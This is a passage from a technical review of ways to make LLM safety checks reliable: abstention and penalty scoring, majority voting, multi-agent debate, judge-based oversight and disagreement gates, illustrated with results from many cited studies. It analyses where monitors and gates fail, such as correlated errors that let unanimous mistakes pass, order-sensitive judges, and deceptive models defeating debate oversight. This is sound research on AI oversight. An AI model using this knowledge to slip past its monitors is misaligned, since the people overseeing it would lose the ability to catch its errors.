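ABCA combines the model's own token probabilities, on which τ_i depends, with the spread of answers across deliberately varied prompts. It therefore samples answers before deciding whether to abstain, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as abstaining before generation, in contrast to earlier methods.

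They compared it with seven baselines, including self-consistency over ten samples, SelfCheckGPT (which has the model assess its own sampled answers) and a debate method called CFMAD. Their paper does not report coverage or selective risk, but its other measures imply the following values for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions:

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk |
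|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 94% | 16% |
| Self-consistency | 92% | 13% |
| CFMAD debate | 92% | 12% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 88% | 13% |
| ABCA | 88% | 8% |

(The overall accuracies printed for the three middle rows are about two points higher than the paper's other figures imply. Using them instead would lower those methods' risk to between 9% and 11%.)

ABCA and SelfCheckGPT have almost the same coverage, so ABCA's lower risk is a real advantage on this dataset. ABCA abstained on 81 of the 84 unanswerable questions, while self-consistency abstained on 42. ABCA's results were less impressive on AbstainQA, a set of academic questions, where its accuracy was 69.6% and CFMAD's was 69.3%. ABCA caught 52% of the unanswerable questions in that set, while a method in which three model instances give feedback to a fourth caught 63%.

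ABCA makes about 25 model calls per question, so Nguyen and colleagues also gave five of the baselines about 20 calls each on 200 questions. ABCA scored 71.5%, the best of these baselines 67.5%, and self-consistency 64.5%. This is better practice than comparing methods at their default cost, but the comparison has three weaknesses:

- Self-consistency used a plain majority vote with no rule for abstaining. The obvious baseline would decline when the largest group of answers falls below a threshold.
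- The comparison left out CFMAD, which had the highest accuracy of the baselines on TruthfulQA.
- ABCA's score and call count are identical to those in the experiment used to choose its settings, so both experiments probably used the same 200 questions. That would favour ABCA.

The settings experiment also shows how much the threshold matters. With strict thresholds, ABCA abstained on 88% of unanswerable questions but answered only 40% of the others correctly. With loose thresholds, the figures were 28% and 57%. Varying the baselines' thresholds in the same way would have allowed a comparison of full risk-coverage curves.

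### How to score an unanswered question

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that this rewards guessing. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps keep hallucinations common because developers use such scores to choose and tune models.

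The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

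The usual remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) effectively sets L at 1, so a model gains by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer from retrieved documents, sets L at 4, which raises the threshold to 80%.

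The *Nature* paper tested how the penalty affects the assessment of a simple safeguard that generates two answers and abstains if they conflict. The published scores imply that the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Selective risk fell from about 47% to 25%, whereas random abstention would have left it unchanged. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and the three other models tested, but it improved all four models' scores when the penalty was L = 1.

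Penalties have their own problems. A system that never answers scores zero, which beats both models in the table when L = 1. The right value of L also depends on the use, since a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film title. It is also unclear whether the prompt should state the penalty. The *Nature* paper recommends stating it, because a model cannot otherwise adjust its caution to the stakes. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to make this adjustment by stating the reward for abstaining in each prompt, which lets a researcher test one model at several operating points. But the *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely state such a threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately left its penalty out of the prompts to measure how the products behave as sold.

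The argument about guessing is mathematically sound for right-or-wrong scoring, but the experiment shows only that the scoring rule changes which system looks better. It does not measure how much benchmarks contribute to hallucination in current models. A study of a safety check doesn't need to settle that question or choose a single penalty. If it publishes the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions, readers can calculate the score for any penalty L.

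## Voting over repeated samples, and debate

A system that samples several answers to estimate its uncertainty can also use them to choose one. Self-consistency chooses the answer with the most votes. In debate, the model instances also process one another's answers before they vote, which takes more compute. Papers often compare debate with a single answer, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of sampling several answers.

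### Self-consistency and the arithmetic of voting

Self-consistency has four steps:

1. Send the same prompt to one model n times. Set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, above zero so that the runs can differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply and ignore the reasoning.
3. Convert equivalent answers to one form, so that "0.5" and "1/2" count together.
4. Return the most common answer, using a tie rule chosen in advance.

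Voting over repeated samples gained 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in the 2023 paper that proposed the method, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026).

If there are two possible answers, n is odd, and each vote is independently right with probability p, then

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

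where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. With five votes that are each right 80% of the time, the chances of three, four and five correct votes are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Nine votes would reach 98.0%. But if each vote is right only 40% of the time, a five-vote majority is right just 31.7% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely.

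With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a vote over enough independent answers is almost certain to be right if the right answer is the most likely one. Their bound requires more than K/Δ² votes, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that is more than 100 votes. They give a separate result for small groups.

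Independence is a strong assumption when all the votes come from one model. Suppose that half the time the five votes are copies of a single draw, and otherwise they are independent. The majority is then right 0.5 × 94.2% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.1% of the time. The gain over a single answer has halved, and no number of votes can raise accuracy above 90%. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a general formula for this loss. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, then n votes carry as much information as

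n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. The example has ρ = 0.5, so its five votes are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.

The formula also takes p as the chance of a right answer on one particular question. A model with 80% accuracy might always get the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, in which case voting changes nothing. Researchers therefore can't use a model's average accuracy to predict the gain from voting and have to measure it.

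### Voting on safety verdicts

Guard models and judges choose from a short list of verdicts, which makes their votes easy to count. A developer can run the check n times on the same case and block it if at least k runs call it harmful. Suppose each run independently catches a harmful case 80% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time. With five runs:

| Votes needed to block | Recall | False positive rate |
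|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

The number of votes needed works like a threshold, so a study should compare a voting judge with a single judge at the same false positive rate.

These figures are optimistic for many real checks. Im's judge of customer-service conversations nearly always repeated its verdict, so voting would have changed very few of its decisions. Voting also adds little to a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning, because a single run already gives the guard's probability for "unsafe". Sampling five verdicts only estimates that probability roughly and takes more compute. Repeated runs are more useful if the model reasons before each verdict and the reasoning varies.

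Voting is harder with free text because two good answers rarely use the same words. A developer can vote on a part that software can compare, such as the name and arguments of a tool call, or use a model to group answers that mean the same thing, though that model can make mistakes. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on news summaries, they had no straightforward way to take a vote, so they reported the best instance in each round. Its scores barely changed from round to round.

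Approving most drafts also doesn't make a particular one safe. If a check approves four of five, the system still has to avoid sending the fifth.

### Debate among peers

In the usual form of debate, all the instances have the same task and may change their answers:

1. In round 0, each of N instances answers the question alone.
2. In round 1, each instance receives the question again with its own answer and the answers of the instances it can see. It then writes a new answer.
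3. The instances repeat this for T rounds, reading the answers from the previous round each time.
4. The software takes a vote on the answers from the last round.

Stopping after round 0 gives a plain vote. Five instances that debate for two further rounds need 15 model calls instead of five.

Suppose three instances check a proposed $80 refund against the shop's $100 limit, on an order that has already had a $30 refund. Two miss the earlier refund and would allow the call, while the third includes it and would escalate. A vote would wrongly allow the refund. In a debate, the other two may switch to the correct answer after reading the third's calculation. But the third may switch to the majority's answer, making the group unanimous and wrong. Debate improves on voting only if it corrects a wrong majority more often than it changes a correct majority to a wrong answer.

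### Debate before a judge

In the other form of debate, two models defend opposite answers, and a judge that lacks some of their knowledge or ability uses their arguments to pick one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, trace it to a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

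Evidence for peer debate doesn't automatically support debate before a judge, or vice versa. Peer debate has to beat a vote by the same models, while debate before a judge has to help the judge more than other uses of the same debaters would. According to Jiang and colleagues, most favourable results for debate before a judge come from tests where the debaters can read reference material that the judge cannot. Instances checking the same customer message have no such difference in knowledge. A closer match to those tests would be a person who has to decide whether to approve an agent's action after two models have read the agent's long activity log.

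The multi-agent judge that Lin and colleagues tested falls between the two forms because its debaters and final judge all run on the same small model and read the same response.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. These cover arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and human preferences between responses. Their average accuracies were:

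| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All instances read one another, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All instances read one another, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each instance reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central instance combines the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote scored highest for both models, even though it used only the answers from round 0 and so needed the fewest calls. In Choi and colleagues' averages, the centralized version of debate scored below a single answer for both models, and so did full debate with Qwen when it ran for three or more rounds. These results contradict their statement that debate consistently outperforms a single answer.

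The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where voting was right 99% of the time and two rounds of full debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods average about 73%. With Llama, voting still leads by more than two points when arithmetic is excluded, so its advantage does not come entirely from that benchmark.

Choi and colleagues found similar results with a 32-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks. When they gave the instances different professional roles, two rounds of full debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2% vs. 82.4%) but much lower on word problems (80.3% vs. 93.7%).

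### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. In their model, each instance has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the other instances' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer appeared.

Let p be the instance's belief in the right answer (that answer's share of the total weight), S its total weight, and m the number of answers it reads. If the instances that wrote those answers also have an average belief of p, about m·p of the answers will be right. The expected new belief is then

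(S·p + m·p) / (S + m) = p

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. For example, an instance with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer. If it reads five answers and three are right, its weights become 6 and 4, so its belief stays at 60%. Four right answers would raise its belief to 70% and two would lower it to 50%, but on average these changes cancel out.

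Debate can still make the vote less accurate. All five instances have read the same five answers, so a round of mostly wrong answers pushes them all toward the wrong answer, and their next votes are correlated. If each instance starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, the majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round.

The argument assumes that the possible answers form a fixed list and that each instance's belief matches the average belief of the instances it reads, as happens when identical instances all read one another. Most importantly, it assumes that an instance counts the other answers without considering the reasons for them. Supporters of debate expect it to work because good reasons persuade, so the argument leaves out the effect in dispute. It can show what would happen if reasons had no effect, but not that they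 have none.

Choi and colleagues found that the instances' average accuracy stayed nearly flat across rounds, as the model predicts. They also tried a rule that lets an instance keep any answer that matched the previous majority. With Qwen, this raised the two-round average to about 76%, close to but not above the plain vote.

### Equal budgets and revising alone

The plain vote in that study used fewer calls than debate, but *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) gave both methods the same number of calls. In the debate, three instances each answered and then revised twice, for nine replies, while the control voted over nine independent answers. Across 23 open models and four tasks in mathematics and multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote. Debate and the vote differed significantly only on common-sense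 questions, where the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. Debate generated about as many tokens as the vote, but it took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the instances reread one another's answers.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that a technical fault can make debate look worse than it is. A debate transcript grows each round and can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The instance then has no room to reply, and the scoring software counts its empty answer as wrong. This happened with five models that write long reasoning. Debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points at first, and by 0.06 points after reruns with a larger window. Any study of debate should report how many final answers were empty.

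Even if debate beats a vote over independent answers, the gain might come from the chance to reconsider rather than from seeing other instances' answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In one condition the copies read one another's answers, and in the other each copy saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended with a vote.

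| Model and test | Single answer | Debate | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, academic questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, academic questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

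In mathematics, Qwen did slightly better by revising alone than by debating, and used less than a third of the tokens. If the only baseline had been a single answer, debate would have looked very effective. The differences between debate and revising alone were significant for Ministral on both tests and for Qwen on academic questions, but not for Llama.

In another condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen then scored 63.2% in mathematics, significantly higher than with real debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that this reasoning may still have contained useful arithmetic steps. In the real debates, each copy saw at most about 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, and longer excerpts might have helped.

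In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-4o, and let its instances read each other's full reasoning. Five instances answered 4,900 academic multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed, each instance reconsidered its answer separately under three conditions: alone, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
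|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote without revision | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after revising alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after reading the others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading the others' reasoning used 57% more tokens than revising alone and gave exactly the same majority-vote accuracy, because it corrected 107 wrong majorities and turned 107 right ones wrong. On the disputed questions, 45.9% of individual answers were right after reading the others' reasoning, compared with 42.2% after revising alone. This improvement goes against the martingale model, which predicts flat accuracy.

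Hao and colleagues also found that instances changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered them alone. A study that credits every changed answer to debate would therefore overstate the effect of debate. Their test had only one round of revision, and the instances ran at temperature 0 and disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. A more varied group might gain more from debate.

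How researchers equalize the budget can also affect the result. In *Think More or Read More?*, reading and writing share one limited token window, so every message an instance reads leaves less room for its own reasoning. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings across five open models and four reasoning tasks. Voting's lead was largest with small windows and almost disappeared with a large one.

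Hu and colleagues instead limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. They tested two small models on word problems and on questions that require combining several facts. Debate came first in one of the four pairings of model and question type, scoring 43.7% with Llama on the multi-fact questions, compared with 40.3% for three votes. It also used more of its 960 tokens than voting did. On word problems, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting.

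Voting can be a weak baseline too. In the same study, voting over three Ministral answers scored 74.7% on word problems, while one answer at temperature 0 scored 90.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the voting temperature of 0.7 was too high for this model. Researchers should tune the settings for voting as carefully as those for debate.

### Results that favour debate

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports that debate beat a vote with the same number of calls. The models had to infer unstated attributes of 1,610 products, such as the neckline of a dress, from a photo and a title. Two GPT-4o instances debating for five rounds made ten calls and scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten runs. Huang and Caragea argue that debate helps the instances connect clues in the image and the text.

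The debate figure is probably too high. Another table in the paper lists 86.83% for the same setup, and the higher figure matches what you get by picking the best round separately for each product category. At 86.83%, debate beats the vote by only about two products.

Another result in the same table is better evidence for debate. Two instances with a single exchange scored 87.42%, getting about 12 more products right than the vote while using four calls instead of ten. Huang and Caragea compared different numbers of rounds on the test data, so this result needs repeating on new products. It still suggests that a short debate might sometimes beat a larger vote.

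Debate can also correct a wrong majority, particularly when the models differ. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Across individual answers, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by about two to one.

Yet the 80 mixed teams of three models scored 1.04 points lower on average after debating than a vote over nine answers from the same models. Debate can correct many wrong majorities and still lose if a larger vote produces fewer of them, or if debate overturns some correct ones. Debate significantly beat the vote in only one arrangement, by 2.8 points on academic questions, using teams of five instances drawn from four models, with the weakest model included twice. With so many comparisons, that one result could be chance.

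Personas did not help either. When Ferreira and colleagues told instances to adopt different reasoning styles, accuracy fell compared with ordinary debate. The loss was largest when the three personas were nearly identical, at 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three tasks with room to improve. If debaters receive special instructions, the study also needs a control with the same instructions but no debate, since the instructions alone can change accuracy.

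For debate before a judge, Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weaker models acted as judges, with these average accuracies:

| Help given to the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion between the two models | 62.1% |

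On average, debate was no more useful to the judge than knowing which two answers to choose between, since choosing at random between the two models' answers would be right 50% of the time. Its benefit seems much larger if this baseline is left out. Debate did better than independent arguments in 4 of 12 combinations of models and tests, by at most three points.

The collaborative version is stronger evidence that an exchange can help. In this version, the two models look for the exact point on which they disagree and may change their answers. Collaboration beat independent arguments by about five points on average. But always picking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, and a developer could often guess from earlier tests which model is stronger.

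The outcome also depended on how strong the judge was. With one pair of models, the collaborative version was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but debate was about three points better for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. This vulnerability is a serious limitation for supervising a model that may be deceptive.

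### Debate on safety tasks

Nearly all of these results concern mathematics, question answering or product data. One of Choi and colleagues' seven benchmarks, HH-RLHF, is a partial exception because it contains human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. On this benchmark, debate beat the vote by one to three points for both models when all the instances read one another's answers. But every score was between 44% and 54%, which is close to guessing if the model has to choose between two responses.

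In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) applied debate directly to safety. Several models respond to a prompt designed to elicit harmful output, then read and criticize one another's responses over several rounds. A separate evaluator labels every response as safe or unsafe. If any are unsafe, another component writes a lesson about the mistake and stores it for later prompts. Asad and colleagues also tested versions with extra participants, such as one that questions the others' assumptions.

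On HarmBench, debate alone reportedly reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7%, and debate with stored lessons reduced them by more than 23.5%. These results cover only harmful prompts, so they do not show how often debate makes a model refuse harmless requests. The main measure, the error rate, counts responses from every round. A user would normally see only the final response, so a study of a deployed system should report the error rate for final responses separately.

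A study would have to compare debate with models that revise their responses alone for the same number of rounds before it could attribute the reduction to debate. The stored lessons need their own control, because a single model could use them without debate. One version of the memory turns lessons into rules that reject matching prompts before any model responds, so a gain from those rules would be evidence for a filter rather than debate.

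Lin and colleagues' multi-agent judge also concerns safety, but its gain from debate lacks a control with an equal budget.

It is unclear how well the findings from mathematics carry over to safety verdicts. Debate could be less useful here, because an instance can check a peer's calculation but may have no comparable way to check whether a vague policy forbids a request. Debate could still help if one instance finds a clause in a long policy that the others missed. Voting could also fail, because all the instances may misread the policy in the same way.

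### Which control a debate claim needs

Anyone who claims that peer debate improves a safety check should compare debate with a vote over independent samples, not just with a single answer. The samples should come from the same models, in the same proportions and with the same budget. To show that the model instances learn from one another, the study also needs a condition in which each instance revises its answer alone before the vote, with the same prompts and number of rounds.

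Researchers should also save the answers from round 0. These can be used for a smaller vote without extra model calls, and they show how many wrong majorities the debate corrected and how many right ones it overturned. For safety verdicts, the study should compare all the methods at the same false positive rate. If the debate produces free text, an independent scorer should assess the final responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

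Debate before a judge needs different controls: the judge alone, the judge with independent arguments from the same debaters, and a rule that always accepts the stronger debater's answer. The judge and debaters should also differ in knowledge or ability as they would in the intended use. If the intended judge is a person, a test with a small language model as judge provides only indirect evidence.

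## Disagreement gates: stopping when the checkers differ

The outcome of a vote doesn't show how close it was. In the refund example, one of the three checkers detected the earlier refund, but the other two outvoted it. A disagreement gate, which withholds or escalates a case when independent answers or verdicts differ, would have sent that refund to a person.

A disagreement gate collects votes, as self-consistency does, and leaves some cases undecided, as abstention does, so researchers can measure it by coverage and selective risk. For safety verdicts, it needs two thresholds instead of the one that a vote needs. With three checkers, for instance, a gate might allow a request that none of them flags as harmful, block one that all three flag, and escalate the rest.

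### Choosing the checkers and the margin

The vote margin measures how far the checkers agree. If k checkers give yes-or-no verdicts and s of them call the case harmful, the margin is

m = |2s − k|

The margin is the leading answer's votes minus the runner-up's, a definition that also works when there are more than two possible answers. If seven checkers split four to three, the margin is 1, and if all seven agree, it is 7. The gate escalates every case whose margin is below a chosen value.

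Requiring unanimity is the strictest setting, and it gets stricter as the panel grows. Three independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time disagree on 27% of cases, and seven disagree on 52%. A larger panel therefore usually needs a lower margin.

The checkers can be repeated runs of one model, but a model that gets a case wrong often makes the same mistake on every run. For example, a gate that compared two runs of Im's judge would have escalated fewer than 2% of the episodes. To get more useful disagreement, a developer can change the order of the evidence between runs, use different models, or add a validator such as a test suite, which fails for different reasons than a model does.

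The gate also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Counting an unreadable reply as a disagreement is the cautious choice, and evidence below suggests such replies are common on hard cases.

Whoever receives an escalated case should probably see all the conflicting verdicts, not just the most common one. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a debate system with a shared memory. On 122 questions with a planted false fact, the answers' word overlap with the correct answer (F1) rose from 0.116 to 0.456 when the agents saw all the conflicting facts instead of only the top-ranked one. However, the gain on such questions was only 0.084 under the retrieval limit the study originally set, and the study did not test a disagreement gate.

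### Three checkers that share mistakes

Suppose three checkers are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. They disagree on the remaining 27%.

Now suppose that all three fail together on 5% of cases, perhaps because the evidence is misleading, and make independent errors on the rest. To keep each checker's overall error rate at 10%, the error rate q on the other cases has to satisfy

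0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

so q is about 5.3%. For 10,000 cases, the two situations compare as follows:

| | Independent errors | Joint failure on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 7,290 | 8,078 |
| Split, so escalated | 2,700 | 1,421 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 501 |
| Wrong majorities in total | 280 | 576 |
| Wrong majorities among the escalated cases | 270 | 75 |
| Wrong majorities found by escalating as many cases at random | 76 | 82 |

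When the checkers fail together, the gate escalates about half as many cases and lets through 50 times as many unanimous errors. A company that tracked only the escalation rate might conclude that its checkers had improved.

The bigger problem, shown in the last two rows, is that joint failures can make the gate useless even when each checker is as accurate as before. If errors are independent, nearly every wrong majority is a split vote, so reviewing the split cases finds almost all of them. But most wrong majorities are unanimous when the checkers fail together, and reviewing the split cases then finds slightly fewer errors than reviewing the same number of cases picked at random.

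The usual measure of shared mistakes is the correlation between two checkers' errors. If both have error rate e, it is

ρ = (share of cases both get wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e))

This is 0 for the independent checkers and about 0.47 for the others.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model can make nearly all their mistakes together. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) had panels of language models review changes to computer systems. A panel of copies of one model approved 21.0% of the unsafe changes. In a simulation, the same panel approved 4.9% if errors were uncorrelated and 21.0% if they were fully correlated, so running the model several times seems to have added nothing.

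Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven judges from seven providers whether 600 computer programs were correct. All seven were wrong on at least eight of the programs. Seven judges guessing at random would all be wrong on about five, and these judges were far more accurate than that. This may be partly because some programs contain faults that are hard for any reader to see. Shu also cites Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that panels of judges have far fewer effective votes than members because their errors are correlated.

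A developer can't infer how correlated the checkers' errors are from the number of companies involved, and has to measure it on labelled cases from the intended use. Measuring pairs of checkers isn't enough, because a gate fails when all its checkers are wrong together.

### Seven judges before and after a debate

Shu mainly studied how debate affects disagreement among judges. Seven other models wrote the 600 programs, and an extended set of tests determined which ones were correct. Each judge first gave a verdict without seeing the others'. In each of three further rounds, it saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again.

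In the first round, the judges were unanimous on 25% of the programs and split four to three on 98 (16%). The majority was right on 65.3% of those 98 and on 85.5% of the others, so it was more likely to be wrong when the vote was narrow.

The later rounds cover fewer programs, because Shu dropped a program once any judge's reply was unreadable. On the 291 programs that remained throughout, agreement rose sharply after one round of debate:

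| | Unanimous | Split four to three | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 programs | 91.8% |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 2 programs | 92.4% |
| After round 2 | 98.6% | none | 92.4% |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | none | 92.4% |

The majority was wrong on 24 programs before the debate and on 22 after it. Eight of the 24 errors were unanimous before the debate. All 22 errors after the debate were unanimous, so a gate placed at that point would have caught none of them.

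The debate made individual judges more accurate, although the accuracy of their majority vote barely changed. The published counts imply that the average judge was right on at most 86% of the programs before the debate and about 92% after it. Most of the judges who changed their minds had been wrong. But the debate also removed the disagreement that a gate relies on.

Debate explains less of this than it seems to. Shu repeated the second verdict under several conditions, using 280 programs with usable replies in all of them:

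| What the judges received before deciding again | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts without reasons | about 90% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | about 94% |

Asking each judge to look again without seeing the others' answers produced about 80% of the increase. Seeing those answers mainly influenced which way the judges moved. In the full debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved toward the majority that the judge had seen. When the judges saw random verdicts, which contained no information about the program, 89.5% of changes still did. Adding the reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points. A gate should therefore use the verdicts judges give before any second look, whether or not they would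 see one another's answers.

Shu also tested a validator as a member of the panel, replacing each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. On a panel of seven, one vote can change the majority only if the margin is 1. Before the debate, the test result corrected the majority on two of the 291 programs, which is little evidence that the validator helps. After the debate, it never changed the outcome. On the 98 narrow votes among all 600 programs, the validator raised accuracy by 5.8 points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

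The 291 programs kept are the easier ones. The judges had split four to three on 4% of them, compared with 31% of the programs dropped after the first debate round. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 dropped programs. Leaving it out gave a similar rise in unanimity, from 55.4% to 95.3%, but still covered only 298 programs. Shu used one debate format and cut the reasoning short, so longer arguments might have had more effect. Unanimity also rose on a set of 141 mathematics problems, from 73.8% to 97.2%, but that test did not repeat all the controls.

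Shu writes that before the debate, dissent had flagged two thirds of the panel's errors. This is correct for the 291 programs, where 16 of the 24 errors were on split votes. But the judges split on 176 of the 291, and 176 programs picked at random would have included about 14.5 of the errors, so requiring unanimity was barely better than chance. On the full set of 600, escalating only the 98 programs on which the seven judges split four to three would have found 34 of the panel's 107 errors, compared with about 17 in 98 random programs. The usefulness of a disagreement gate can therefore depend on which vote margins trigger escalation.

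### Thirteen models and a radiology report

A gate can also compare only whether models answer, ignoring what they say. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models on 614 questions about radiology reports, including 154 whose answers were not in the reports. The models had to copy each answer from the report or say that it wasn't there.

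The gate kept a model's answer only if at least t of the other 12 models also answered the question, and otherwise replaced it with an abstention. Sinha and McDonald chose t on half of the reports and measured the effect on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. With no examples in the prompt, models answered 17.5% of unanswerable questions before gating, and the gate lowered this share by 4.0 percentage points on average. It also raised the share of answerable questions that models declined by 1.0 point, from 11.7%.

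On the full set of questions, the gate withholds about 11 answers per model, about six of them to unanswerable questions. Withholding 11 answers at random would have caught fewer than one answer to an unanswerable question. The gate can't catch a model that copies the wrong passage, because it never compares the answers.

It is less clear whether a developer needs 13 models. The weakest models gained the most, with DeepSeek V3.2 improving by 14.4 points. After gating, the average model still answered about 13.5% of the unanswerable questions and declined about 12.7% of the answerable ones. Gemini 3 Flash alone had rates of 12.3% and 10.0%. This comparison favors Gemini because it was picked after the test results were known, but it shows that a study should include the best single member of the panel.

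Adding an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt with two answerable ones also lowered the rate of false answers, from 17.1% to 14.3%, but it raised wrongful abstention from 10.5% to 14.2%. With that example in the prompt, the gate reduced false answers by only another 1.1 points. The prompt change withheld many more good answers than the gate did, but it needed one model call per question instead of 13.

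### One judge, several orders of evidence

The next gate uses a single model and varies the order of its input. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, gave seven judges 98 tool calls that agents had proposed in customer-service conversations. A judge could allow the call, block it, or ask the user. Each judge saw the same policy, conversation and proposed call in different orders. Reordering them changed six judges' decisions on 17% to 91% of the calls, depending on the judge. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. Repeating the identical input rarely changed any judge's decision, so a gate based on repetition would have missed most of this instability.

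The gate presents the evidence in three random orders and returns a decision only if all three lead to the same one. Otherwise it abstains, and the software denies the call or passes it to a person. The orders stay fixed and secret, so the person who submits a request can't influence them.

To test the gate, Bounite and Iklassov evaluated each call twice with different sets of orders and counted a contradiction if both evaluations reached a decision and the decisions differed. The table gives the results for four of the seven judges:

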